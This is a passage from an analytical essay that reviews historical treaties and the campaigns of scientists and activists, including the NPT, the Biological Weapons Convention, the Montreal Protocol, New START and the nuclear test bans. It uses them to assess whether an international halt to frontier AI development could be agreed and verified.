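John F. Kennedy predicted for years that nuclear weapons would spread. Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes his 1960 campaign warning that 10, 15 or 20 countries would be able to build them by the end of 1964. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy feared there would be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

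Kennedy gave his 1963 warning in answer to a question about a ban on nuclear tests, though people often quote it as a forecast that the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept from coming true. He said his hopes for a test ban were "somewhat dimmed". Less than five months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that still allowed underground tests. He had been defending such talks for years. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, Dave Epps Memorial Dinner*, Kennedy (1959) complained that people dismissed them as "visionary and unrealistic".

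The Soviet Union wouldn't sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while Washington was planning a shared NATO nuclear force that might give West Germany a say over such weapons. Then China tested a bomb in October 1964, which reminded both superpowers how many other countries might be next. The United States gave up the NATO force, which Kennedy had said in the same 1963 news conference wasn't essential to American security, and the two governments could then write a joint draft.

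The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was lopsided. Five countries kept their bombs and promised to work towards disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology, while the other members promised never to build a bomb. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, but still joined in 1995.

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has held up well. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* counts one withdrawal in fifty years, by North Korea, and says that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Nine countries have them today, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

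But the treaty can't explain the whole difference, because Kennedy's forecasts were already wrong before it could have had any effect. He had expected at least 10 countries to be capable of building a bomb by the end of 1964. By then five had tested one, and the treaty was still four years away. When it came into force in 1970, there were probably six nuclear powers rather than the 10 he had feared (counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons).

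Other things also held countries back. The United States protected its allies, which gave them less need for a bomb, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to drop their programmes. The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because it attracted countries that didn't much want a bomb anyway, while India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 13 quantitative studies reached varying results. The best argument for the treaty is that its inspections make cheating riskier and give neighbours some confidence that nobody else is building a bomb. That probably explains some of the restraint, but nobody knows how much.

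The treaty is a model for only part of the AI problem. It let the strongest countries keep what they had and stopped others from getting it. If the United States and China agreed to a halt, a similar treaty might help them extend the halt to everyone else. But the treaty doesn't show that the two leading countries would restrain themselves.

### The Biological Weapons Convention (1972)

In the late 1960s, a ban on germ weapons looked unlikely. The Soviet Union wanted any ban to cover chemical weapons as well, and the United States wouldn't give those up without inspections.

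President Nixon changed the situation in November 1969 by renouncing biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought germs were unreliable on a battlefield, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, and governments signed the convention in April 1972. It bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

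The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its germ weapons programme. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that passed as a civilian drug industry, and by the 1980s tens of thousands of people worked on the weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but didn't learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

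Ken Alibek, who had helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, said that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had really stopped theirs. The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections, so it gave countries that complied no way to prove it, and those that doubted their rivals' compliance had a reason to cheat.

The convention is a strange case under the definition of feasibility used here, because governments concluded it easily and it is still in force, but for its first twenty years it failed to stop one of the two countries that mattered most. *Our WMD treaties are working* is more favorable, counting it among the agreements that have helped limit the spread and use of terrible weapons, though some have done more than others. No government now openly claims a right to have germ weapons, and the convention has probably helped with that.

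An AI halt couldn't survive a violation that stayed hidden as long as the Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The world found out about Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons program, 17 years after the convention was signed. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheated would need 12 months at most to overtake a paused leader. The research ban in MIRI's draft has the same weakness as the convention, because inspectors may never be able to verify compliance.

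### The Montreal Protocol (1987)

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States soon banned most CFC sprays, but European producers resisted further controls, and a framework treaty in 1985 contained no limits. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, later recalled that most observers had thought international controls could not be achieved.

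Two months after governments signed that framework, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The discovery caused widespread alarm. Researchers hadn't yet proved what caused the hole when diplomats met in Montreal in September 1987, but governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew stronger, they agreed to phase them out completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the agreement.

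Substitutes made this much easier. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped most of its research on alternatives around 1981, when it no longer expected regulation. It resumed the research in 1986, once controls looked likely, and came out in favour of an international limit. So the prospect of an agreement helped produce the technology that made the agreement cheap. Anyone who judged the chances of an agreement in 1982 by the substitutes then available would have been too pessimistic.

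Members of the Montreal Protocol also agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. A country that stayed out would lose its markets and suppliers, so it had a reason to join whatever it thought about ozone. Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing when it creates this kind of incentive.

Checking compliance was fairly easy too, because the gases end up in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that one of the banned CFCs was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. The cheating had gone on for about five years, but ozone recovers over decades, so there was time to respond.

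The protocol's biggest advantage was economic. An American government analysis estimated that it would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths over more than a century, and cost $21 billion. Cutting CFCs unilaterally would still have brought the country about $1.4 trillion in benefits at the same cost. Unlike the countries in Gan's game, which each do best by racing whatever the other does, the United States did best by cutting CFCs whatever others did, so nobody had to persuade it to trust a rival.

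Conditions are less favourable for an AI agreement. A country that stops alone gives up money and power, and may hand both to a competitor. Nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that offers the same rewards without the danger, although existing models and specialised systems could provide some of the benefits lost in a halt. The protocol's trade rule is the part most worth copying. If only about three factories make the crucial part of an AI chip, as Scher believes, members could refuse to sell chips to any country that stayed out.

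### Two recent disappointments

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. The two countries signed it on 8 April 2010, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Understanding the New START Agreement* (2017). Its prospects in the US Senate looked doubtful for most of that year, because it needed two thirds of the votes and leading Republicans opposed it. The Senate approved it in December by 71 votes to 26.

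The treaty worked as planned for about a decade, and the two countries' inspectors made more than 300 visits in total to each other's bases. The pandemic stopped the visits in 2020, and relations got worse. The two presidents extended the treaty in February 2021, two days before it would have expired, using the only extension its terms allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, while saying it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades.

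The verification methods were about as good as arms control has ever had, but the two governments stopped using them because of disputes over other issues, without anyone having caught a secret arsenal. Plan A relies on Washington and Beijing cooperating for a decade, and MIRI would like the option of several decades. Better sensors would not reduce the risk that unrelated disputes end that cooperation.

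A halt would also need rules for how it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found none that set out criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, lets a member withdraw if that member states which extraordinary events have forced it to leave.

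A fixed expiry date like New START's is easy to understand and impossible to dispute, but Finke worries that AI companies that expected a halt to lapse would spend the last months preparing to race. He still recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for restarting safely. He also recommends a right to withdraw in an emergency with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took roughly four months, so members would have time to react if a country outside the agreement started building one.

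More than two dozen leaders called for a pandemic treaty in March 2021, when COVID-19 had killed millions of people. The disaster strengthened the case for a treaty, but the leaders hadn't settled what it was for. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for sharing samples of new viruses. Richer countries with large drug companies didn't want to force those companies to hand over products or technology.

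Negotiators working on the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement missed their deadline in May 2024, and the United States pulled out of the talks in January 2025. The World Health Assembly adopted a text in May 2025, after four years of work by nearly two hundred governments. It asks participating drug companies to make a fifth of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. But governments left the hardest part, the details of this arrangement, to an annex, and by then the fear that had prompted the talks had mostly gone. Countries couldn't sign the agreement until they had agreed on the annex, so it wasn't yet binding on anyone.

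### Five conditions, and where AI stands

The table compares the cases on five factors that seem to matter. The ratings are rough judgements, and people who know a case well will disagree with some of them.

| Case | Shared fear | Few decisive parties | Ability to check | Cost of restraint | Triggering shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Weak in Moscow | Yes | Poor | Very high | Hiroshima |
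| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Strong | Yes, at first | Good for large plants | Low for the nuclear powers | China's test |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Moderate | Yes | Almost none | Seemed low | None |
| Montreal Protocol | Strong | Yes | Good | Low | Ozone hole |
| New START, by 2026 | Fading | Yes | Good, then unused | Moderate | None |
| Pandemic agreement | Strong but short-lived | No | Poor | Moderate | COVID-19 |
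| AI halt | Uneven | Yes | Good for chips, poor for research | Very high | None on that scale |

Fear of AI today looks more like fear of the bomb in 1946 than in 1968. Many Americans were frightened of the bomb in 1946, but Stalin, who had to agree, didn't appear to be. Many AI researchers are frightened now. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate a halt would see AI as about as dangerous as people saw nuclear war in the 1960s. That may well be true, but the difficult question is whether any such governments exist. Zaidi and Dafoe add that it is easier to understand why a bomb is dangerous than why an AI system might be.

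AI most resembles the successful cases in its small number of decisive parties. Two countries lead in AI, and both the nuclear treaty and the ozone protocol began with a handful of governments that mattered. This is a limited advantage, since the Baruch Plan also needed only two countries and New START had only two members. Unlike in the nuclear cases, private companies do most of the work on AI, so each government would have to control its own industry as well as watch its rival.

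An AI agreement would be harder to verify than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but easier than the Biological Weapons Convention. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a plant that makes bomb material, while research on better algorithms is easier to hide, more like biological research. An agreement focused on chips might do as well as the nuclear treaty for as long as AI development required large amounts of hardware.

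The strongest reason to doubt that a halt is feasible is how much the powerful countries would have to give up. In the agreements that lasted, they gave up things they could easily do without. The United States did not need the NATO force, and CFCs had substitutes. Under the Baruch Plan, Stalin would have had to give up a weapon he badly wanted, and he refused. A halt would be even harder to accept in one respect, because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. More hopefully, they think today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than Truman and Stalin did, though they wrote that in 2021.

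AI has had no shock comparable to Hiroshima or the ozone hole. But the two largest shocks in the table came before the two agreements that fared worst, the Baruch Plan and the pandemic agreement. A shock can get governments to negotiate, but it seems to do little to resolve what divides them. This supports preparing a draft in advance only if the draft addresses the dispute itself, such as who reveals what first.

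A smaller agreement does much better on the same test. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It involved two frightened governments, cost almost nothing, and required no inspections. An incident channel for AI is similar, so the cases here that make a halt look hard are weak evidence against it.

These cases don't give a probability, and they are a biased sample. People remember the unlikely treaties that succeeded and a few major failures, but forget the many proposals that failed with little notice. Suppose diplomats gave each of 100 proposals a 5 percent chance, and five succeeded. Their estimates would have been accurate. But if historians wrote books about the five successes and only one of the failures, a reader of those books would think that experts who call an agreement unlikely are wrong five times out of six.

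The five conditions have a similar weakness, because they were picked with the outcomes already known, and with so few cases another five might have separated success from failure just as well. Whether the Montreal Protocol counts as a success and the Biological Weapons Convention as a partial failure also depends on when you look. In 1978 the convention was in force, hardly anyone outside the Soviet Union knew about Biopreparat, and there was no international agreement on ozone.

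## Historical cases: how scientists and campaigners changed the terms

No campaign could have made Stalin give up the bomb. In other cases, people outside government worked for years towards a particular agreement, and governments later signed something close to it. Governments might have signed anyway, so to judge what extra effort is worth, we need some idea of what would have happened without it.

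Historians can't rerun the Cold War, so they mostly rely on process tracing. The researcher takes a single case, lists the steps by which the cause supposedly led to the result, and looks for evidence that each step happened. A claim that scientists changed a treaty might have four steps: they had an argument, they persuaded someone with access to a leader, that person passed the argument on, and the leader acted because of it.

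Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a test that can rule a claim out but can't confirm it. The claim that an adviser influenced a leader fails if the two never had any contact. Contact doesn't prove the claim, because plenty of advisers meet leaders and change nothing. A "smoking gun", such as meeting minutes in which the leader repeats the adviser's argument, would nearly prove the claim, but its absence proves little because many conversations leave no record.

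Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher starts with even odds that the advice mattered, and would have a 20 percent chance of finding such a minute if it did and a 1 percent chance if it didn't. Finding the minute would raise the probability that the advice mattered to 95 percent, while not finding it would lower the probability only to 45 percent.

### The first test ban

In the 1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests frightened people around the world. President Eisenhower was open to arms control but had his own ideas about where to start, such as sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Drawing on his years of research into protest and American arms control, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf concludes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that protest at home and abroad made the administration realise that talks would have to put nuclear testing first.

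The two sides then got stuck on the same question as in 1946, whether inspections or the ban should come first. In April 1958 Eisenhower suggested that scientists from both sides work out how to monitor a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had dismissed such talks as a delaying tactic, but he accepted a month later. A Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August. Its members were official delegates, though their governments had told them to treat the matter as technical. They agreed that a ban could be policed and, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, recommended a network of 170 to 180 control posts. Diplomats started negotiating in October.

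The agreement among the scientists soon fell apart, as Barth describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. In 1958 they had extrapolated from the seismic record of a single underground explosion. New American tests that autumn suggested that small explosions were harder to detect than the experts had thought. When the two sides met again in late 1959, they couldn't agree on how strong a signal an explosion of a given size would produce. If Y is the size of the explosion in kilotons and M is its seismic magnitude, they fitted the data like this:

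- American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + 2/3 × log Y

The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, but at 1 kiloton they give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. This gap mattered a lot because small earthquakes are so common. The Americans thought inspectors would have to pick out a 1-kiloton test from 25,000 similar earthquakes a year, while the Soviet side's final figure was 3,000.

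Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who supported arms control, argued that a country could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern, which would weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, although this theory was awkward for his own cause. Barth saw no sign that either side was lying, and the data were thin enough to allow both readings.

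The experts helped by giving the diplomats a reason to start talking, but they couldn't settle a question when their governments wanted different answers. A panel of American and Chinese scientists might split in the same way over how large a training run could be hidden from inspectors.

### What Pugwash added

The Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, were less official. They began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with money from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* describes how Eaton's public friendliness towards Khrushchev led to a breach with the scientists in 1960. Afterwards the organisation was almost always close to insolvency, according to *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, an online reference entry. Joseph Rotblat, who led it for many years, said it ran "on a shoestring".

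By the early 1960s, much of the dispute over nuclear testing had narrowed to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Americans suggested 20 visits and the Soviets offered three. By February 1963 Washington wanted seven, and Moscow said it might agree to two or three. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists had come up with "black boxes", sealed unmanned stations that would record tremors and might replace some of the visits. Khrushchev took up the idea. The Federation of American Scientists reported in March 1963 that the American government saw it only as a supplement to inspections.

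British Pugwash (2025) says that this meeting influenced the treaty signed later that year. The claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not the underground tests that black boxes were meant to detect. Eisenhower had also offered a ban starting with atmospheric tests in 1959, which Khrushchev refused, so the terms were available four years before both governments wanted them.

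Barth attributes the change to the Cuban missile crisis. Declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive show that Washington was also worried about world opinion, its allies and the spread of the bomb to other countries. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, also helped a little by visiting Khrushchev twice on President Kennedy's behalf, in 1962 and 1963. The historian Allen Pietrobon (2016) argues that the visits mattered, but grants that Cousins played only a small part. Khrushchev told Cousins that private remarks by Americans had led him to think three inspections would be enough, and that he felt foolish when Washington asked for more. Finding out about such a misunderstanding is useful, though an ambassador might have done it just as well.

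Without Pugwash or Cousins, the two governments would probably still have signed a partial ban at around the same time. The protests over fallout look more important, because without them it is hard to see why governments would have begun arms control by restricting nuclear tests.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Underground testing continued for decades, and the usual argument against a ban was that nobody could verify compliance. In the early 1960s the Pentagon increased its funding of earthquake science more than thirtyfold. By the end of the decade seismologists could monitor tests about as well as negotiators had wanted in 1963, but no ban followed. According to van der Vink and Paine's study of the 1980s talks, opponents of a ban misrepresented the remaining uncertainties as a fatal flaw so that testing could continue. Better monitoring technology doesn't help much if a government is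 using the lack of it as an excuse.

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended his country's nuclear tests in August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused. That October the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a friend of Gorbachev's, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site, in Kazakhstan. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), a tribute to Velikhov, calls this an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy.

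On 22 May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed a joint project to monitor American and Soviet nuclear test sites. Six days later the NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, says his group raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export licence in little more than a week. Scripps, an oceanography institute in California, lent most of the first instruments. The first station was running on 9 July, and there were three by the end of August.

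The team's speed in getting into the country and taking measurements may have mattered, because some members of the Politburo strongly opposed letting Americans in without getting anything in return. On the day the first station opened, the Communist Party's Central Committee endorsed the project. In its resolution, CPSU CC (1986), it told the party's propaganda department to promote the project and ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda*. One of the American scientists went even though he already suspected, rightly, that the Soviets had more than scientific motives, as he had told the Los Angeles Times in *Seismology Experts*.

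Both governments got in the way. The Reagan administration wouldn't let Soviet seismologists visit the planned sites in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the measuring method it preferred. So the two teams chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples in California. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it had the Kazakh stations switched off around each of its own tests, and for a while they were down about half the time. (This did mean that an American environmental group was getting advance notice of Soviet nuclear explosions.)

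The clearest effect was in Congress. In August 1986 Representative Ed Markey showed the first seismogram on the floor of the House, which voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for all but the smallest tests. The Senate refused that year and in the next two.

Gorbachev's government was already willing to open up, and the NRDC gave it an American partner when the American government wouldn't be one. Without the NRDC, Moscow would probably have shown its openness in some other way, since it accepted inspectors at missile bases in 1987. But the House would have had no working example to cite in the summer of 1986. That was very good value for $1 million, even though it only changed votes, not policy, for the next six years.

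### How American testing ended

Cortright (2025), in *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*, gives activists much of the credit for the US moratorium on nuclear testing. They collected a million signatures in three months, and thousands of protesters went to the Nevada test site to commit civil disobedience. One of them, Mike Kopetski, was elected to Congress and led the 1992 fight there for the moratorium. Supporters attached it to a spending bill that included money for President Bush's home state of Texas. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 26, and Bush reluctantly signed.

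By then the Soviet Union no longer existed. Protests in Kazakhstan had shut down its main test site after an explosion leaked in 1989, and Russia had stopped testing and was asking the Americans to follow. The end of the Cold War created an opportunity to change policy, and the campaigners had a bill and sponsors ready. Congress might eventually have acted without the campaigners, but their six earlier years of effort suggest that it wouldn't have acted if the Cold War had continued.

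The law allowed up to 15 more tests before a complete halt in 1996. In spring 1993 the weapons laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, to approve all 15. She had no background in nuclear weapons and surprised her staff by asking for a meeting to learn more. Von Hippel, who was there, describes the meeting in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). He and Ray Kidder, a retired weapons expert, argued that the tests had little technical justification. Another adviser thought some tests were politically necessary to win the laboratories' support for a treaty. Von Hippel recalls that a laboratory director then said that if the laboratories got as much money for not testing as for testing, they "could see it your way."

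O'Leary recommended holding no tests. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed with her, and President Clinton sided with her. The White House then made sure the weapons programme got at least $3.6 billion a year.

This meeting is the best evidence here that outsiders changed a decision. We know who spoke, and that an undecided official then acted against the advice of more powerful colleagues. The evidence calls for some caution because Clinton wanted a test ban anyway and the main witness is also one of the people credited with the change. But it seems likely that without the meeting the United States would have carried out at least some of the 15 tests. Stopping them also required a payment to the people who stood to lose.

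Governments finished negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear tests, in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it still isn't in force, although 178 countries have ratified it. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since 1996. In late 2025 President Trump said that America would test again. Cortright thinks the preparations would take 18 months or more.

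### How an American idea reached Moscow

In the 1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. A group of American experts thought ABMs would make war more likely, though most people would call them purely defensive. Suppose each country has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200. If one country fires all of its warheads first, 800 get through. If the other then has only 250 left to strike back with, the attacker's defence stops 200 of them and 50 get through. The defence protects much better against retaliation than against a first strike, so in a crisis each side has a reason to attack first. The obvious remedy is to build more warheads, which speeds up the arms race.

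In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that these experts played a key role in creating the ideas and practice that both governments came to share. He calls them an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share a theory of how something works. Many Soviet officials found the theory strange. In 1967 the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin told the Americans that defences save lives and that offensive weapons were the problem.

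The political scientist Matthew Evangelista describes in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) how American scientists took the argument for limiting missile defences to the Pugwash conferences and to a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of them. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who knew him thought the meetings had changed his mind. Members of the Soviet group knew top leaders or worked for people who did. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. They cut this to one in 1974, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

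The early links in this chain are well supported, but the last one isn't. Nobody has found a record of a Soviet scientist persuading the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy's notes of a 1994 interview, says that the archives held less than one might hope. Soviet negotiators did use the American argument, but they would have had reason to even if they didn't believe it, because the Americans liked hearing it.

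A simpler explanation is that Soviet missile defences were working badly and Brezhnev wanted an agreement with Washington. If he had already decided that the defences were useless, he gave up almost nothing by signing and would have done so without the scientists. If he still had hopes for them, it is hard to explain why he agreed to limit them unless someone had convinced him that they were dangerous. The evidence doesn't show which is true.

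Even if the scientists' influence was decisive, leaders were already inclined to agree with them, and the effort took years of repeated meetings. The treaty's direct effect was also modest, since the Soviet Union kept adding warheads rapidly. Its main benefit was probably that it got the two governments used to making agreements.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement began in 1980, when the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal became very popular, and in June 1982 about a million people marched in New York. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but it had so many qualifications that it did not affect policy, and the freeze never happened.

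Knopf thinks the movement changed American policy all the same. Reagan had wanted to complete a huge arms build-up before negotiating. Under pressure from the freeze, his administration agreed to talk earlier than it had intended and hurried to produce proposals of its own. Knopf also mentions some evidence that the movement brought out a dislike of nuclear weapons that Reagan already had. The timing fits. Reagan gave a notably conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev came to power, so Gorbachev can't be the reason for it. (He was also about to run for re-election, and a NATO exercise the previous November had alarmed Moscow, so the freeze isn't the only candidate.)

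The case against crediting the protests is that the early talks achieved nothing, and Soviet negotiators walked out of them in late 1983. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to destroy all their intermediate-range missiles until 1987. By then Gorbachev had accepted intrusive inspections and had stopped insisting that the United States limit its missile defences first, and protests in New York cannot explain those changes. Some people credit Reagan's military build-up, which the protesters opposed, with forcing Gorbachev to change course. Von Hippel and his co-authors give some of the credit to Soviet scientists, especially Andrei Sakharov, who argued publicly in Moscow that space defences would be easy to get round.

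I don't think we have to choose.

The freeze movement helps explain why the talks started when they did, but they succeeded because of the change in Moscow. This matches Knopf's broader finding that protest can put arms control on the agenda, has little influence on the details once serious negotiations begin, and can help again when a treaty needs ratifying. The 1987 treaty would probably have happened without the freeze movement, perhaps somewhat later, but probably not without Gorbachev.

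### Treaties without the great powers

In 1992 six charities started a campaign to ban anti-personnel landmines, which were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year. The usual forum for such a treaty was the UN's Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block a decision. So in October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed it and invited governments to return to Ottawa in 14 months to sign a ban. Norway, Austria, South Africa and other middle powers helped. The United States wanted an exception for Korea and didn't get it. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty.

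The charities supplied the evidence and the moral argument, and Axworthy supplied a procedure that no great power could veto. He could have done little without their campaign, but the ban would probably have remained stalled for years if he, or someone like him, had not acted. Countries that joined the treaty have since destroyed tens of millions of mines, and the open trade in them has almost stopped.

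The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban. It can do a lot of good without them, because every country that gives up mines makes some fields safer. But if 150 countries signed a halt to AI development and the two with most of the chips stayed out, the danger would be almost the same. Middle powers could still write rules, host talks or refuse to sell chip-making equipment, but because they aren't in the AI race, they can't stop it.

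The ban has also weakened where people feel most threatened. Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty in 2025 and 2026.

Campaigners tried the same approach with nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, worked with sympathetic governments to hold conferences on what a nuclear war would do to people. In 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and the treaty came into force in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member, and the treaty has probably not led anyone to dismantle a warhead.

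According to Knopf, the treaty's supporters knew that the nuclear states and their allies would stay out, and hoped that it would gradually strengthen the norm against the weapons. He suspects that the conferences did more to reduce the danger than the treaty, at least in the short run, because they taught diplomats what the weapons do. The treaty may still strengthen the norm, but after nearly twenty years, a well-run campaign backed by more than a hundred governments has had little visible effect on the countries that matter most. A lopsided vote at the United Nations for a halt to AI development would therefore not be a sign that a halt is close.

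### Who gets the credit

Much of what we know about these campaigns comes from the people who ran them. Cochran and von Hippel wrote about their own project, and British Pugwash wrote about Pugwash. In 1972 the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov listed six treaties that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, both of which had much stronger causes. Praise from leaders isn't much better evidence. Gorbachev reportedly told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists were crucial in shaping his views, but he may have been being polite. Kraft (2018) is more careful. She thinks Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, but says only that it "may" have influenced policy directly.

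Sources can also understate the influence of scientists and campaigners, because officials like to present decisions as their own. A Soviet leader, for example, had good reason not to write down that an American physicist had persuaded him.

As with treaties, the successes get most of the attention. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, explains that Pugwash was an especially interesting case for a funder concerned with global catastrophes partly because it had won a Nobel Peace Prize. Choosing a case for that reason makes sense for learning how large a success can be, but not how common success is.

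When several causes coincide, judging a campaign by whether it was necessary can also understate its effect. Suppose a treaty needs any two of three things: a crisis, a willing leader and an active campaign. The crisis and the leader each have an independent 50 percent chance of appearing. Without the campaign, the treaty needs both, so its chance is 25 percent. With the campaign, it needs only one of them, so its chance rises by 50 percentage points to 75 percent.

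In a third of the successes, though, both the crisis and the leader are present. A historian who studies one of those cases will correctly conclude that the treaty would have happened without the campaign. The campaigners were still right to run it, because they couldn't have known in advance that they would get both. So a finding that Pugwash or the freeze was probably unnecessary doesn't show that the effort was a poor bet at the time. Judging how good a bet it was would require counting the failed campaigns as well.

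## Treaty statistics and forecasts

More than 250,000 treaties exist, and researchers have measured what some of them achieved. This research helps in judging what an agreement is worth, but much less in judging the odds of getting one, because failed campaigns leave few records and the data nearly always start with a treaty that states have already signed.

### Do treaties work?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the statistical research on treaties with more than two members. Mathieu Poirier, a member of the team, says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine. In all, the team analysed 53 treaties.

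Treaties on trade and finance mostly did what their members intended. The team found no measurable effect in the other five fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Some treaties may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards, possibly because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

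This result is discouraging for anyone who wants a security treaty on AI, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that "no measurable effect" can mean that a treaty failed or that nobody has studied it well enough. Many studies compare members with non-members, so a treaty that changes how both behave can appear to have no effect. The review also excludes two-member treaties, such as the missile agreements between Washington and Moscow, which are the closest precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

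The team also looked at which features made treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was the only design choice that showed promise. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. That looks bad for AI proposals that put most of their effort into inspection. But inspection was never supposed to work by itself. In Gan's model, monitoring deters cheating only because the other side restarts its own programme when it finds out. The finding is a warning against a treaty that lets inspectors report a violation and then leaves everyone to decide what to do about it. (It is also only a correlation. Governments may write penalties into the treaties they already intend to keep.)

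Smaller groups of negotiators got better results, and Poirier says fewer than about five countries seems to work. This favours starting with the United States and China, as both MIRI's draft and Plan A do.

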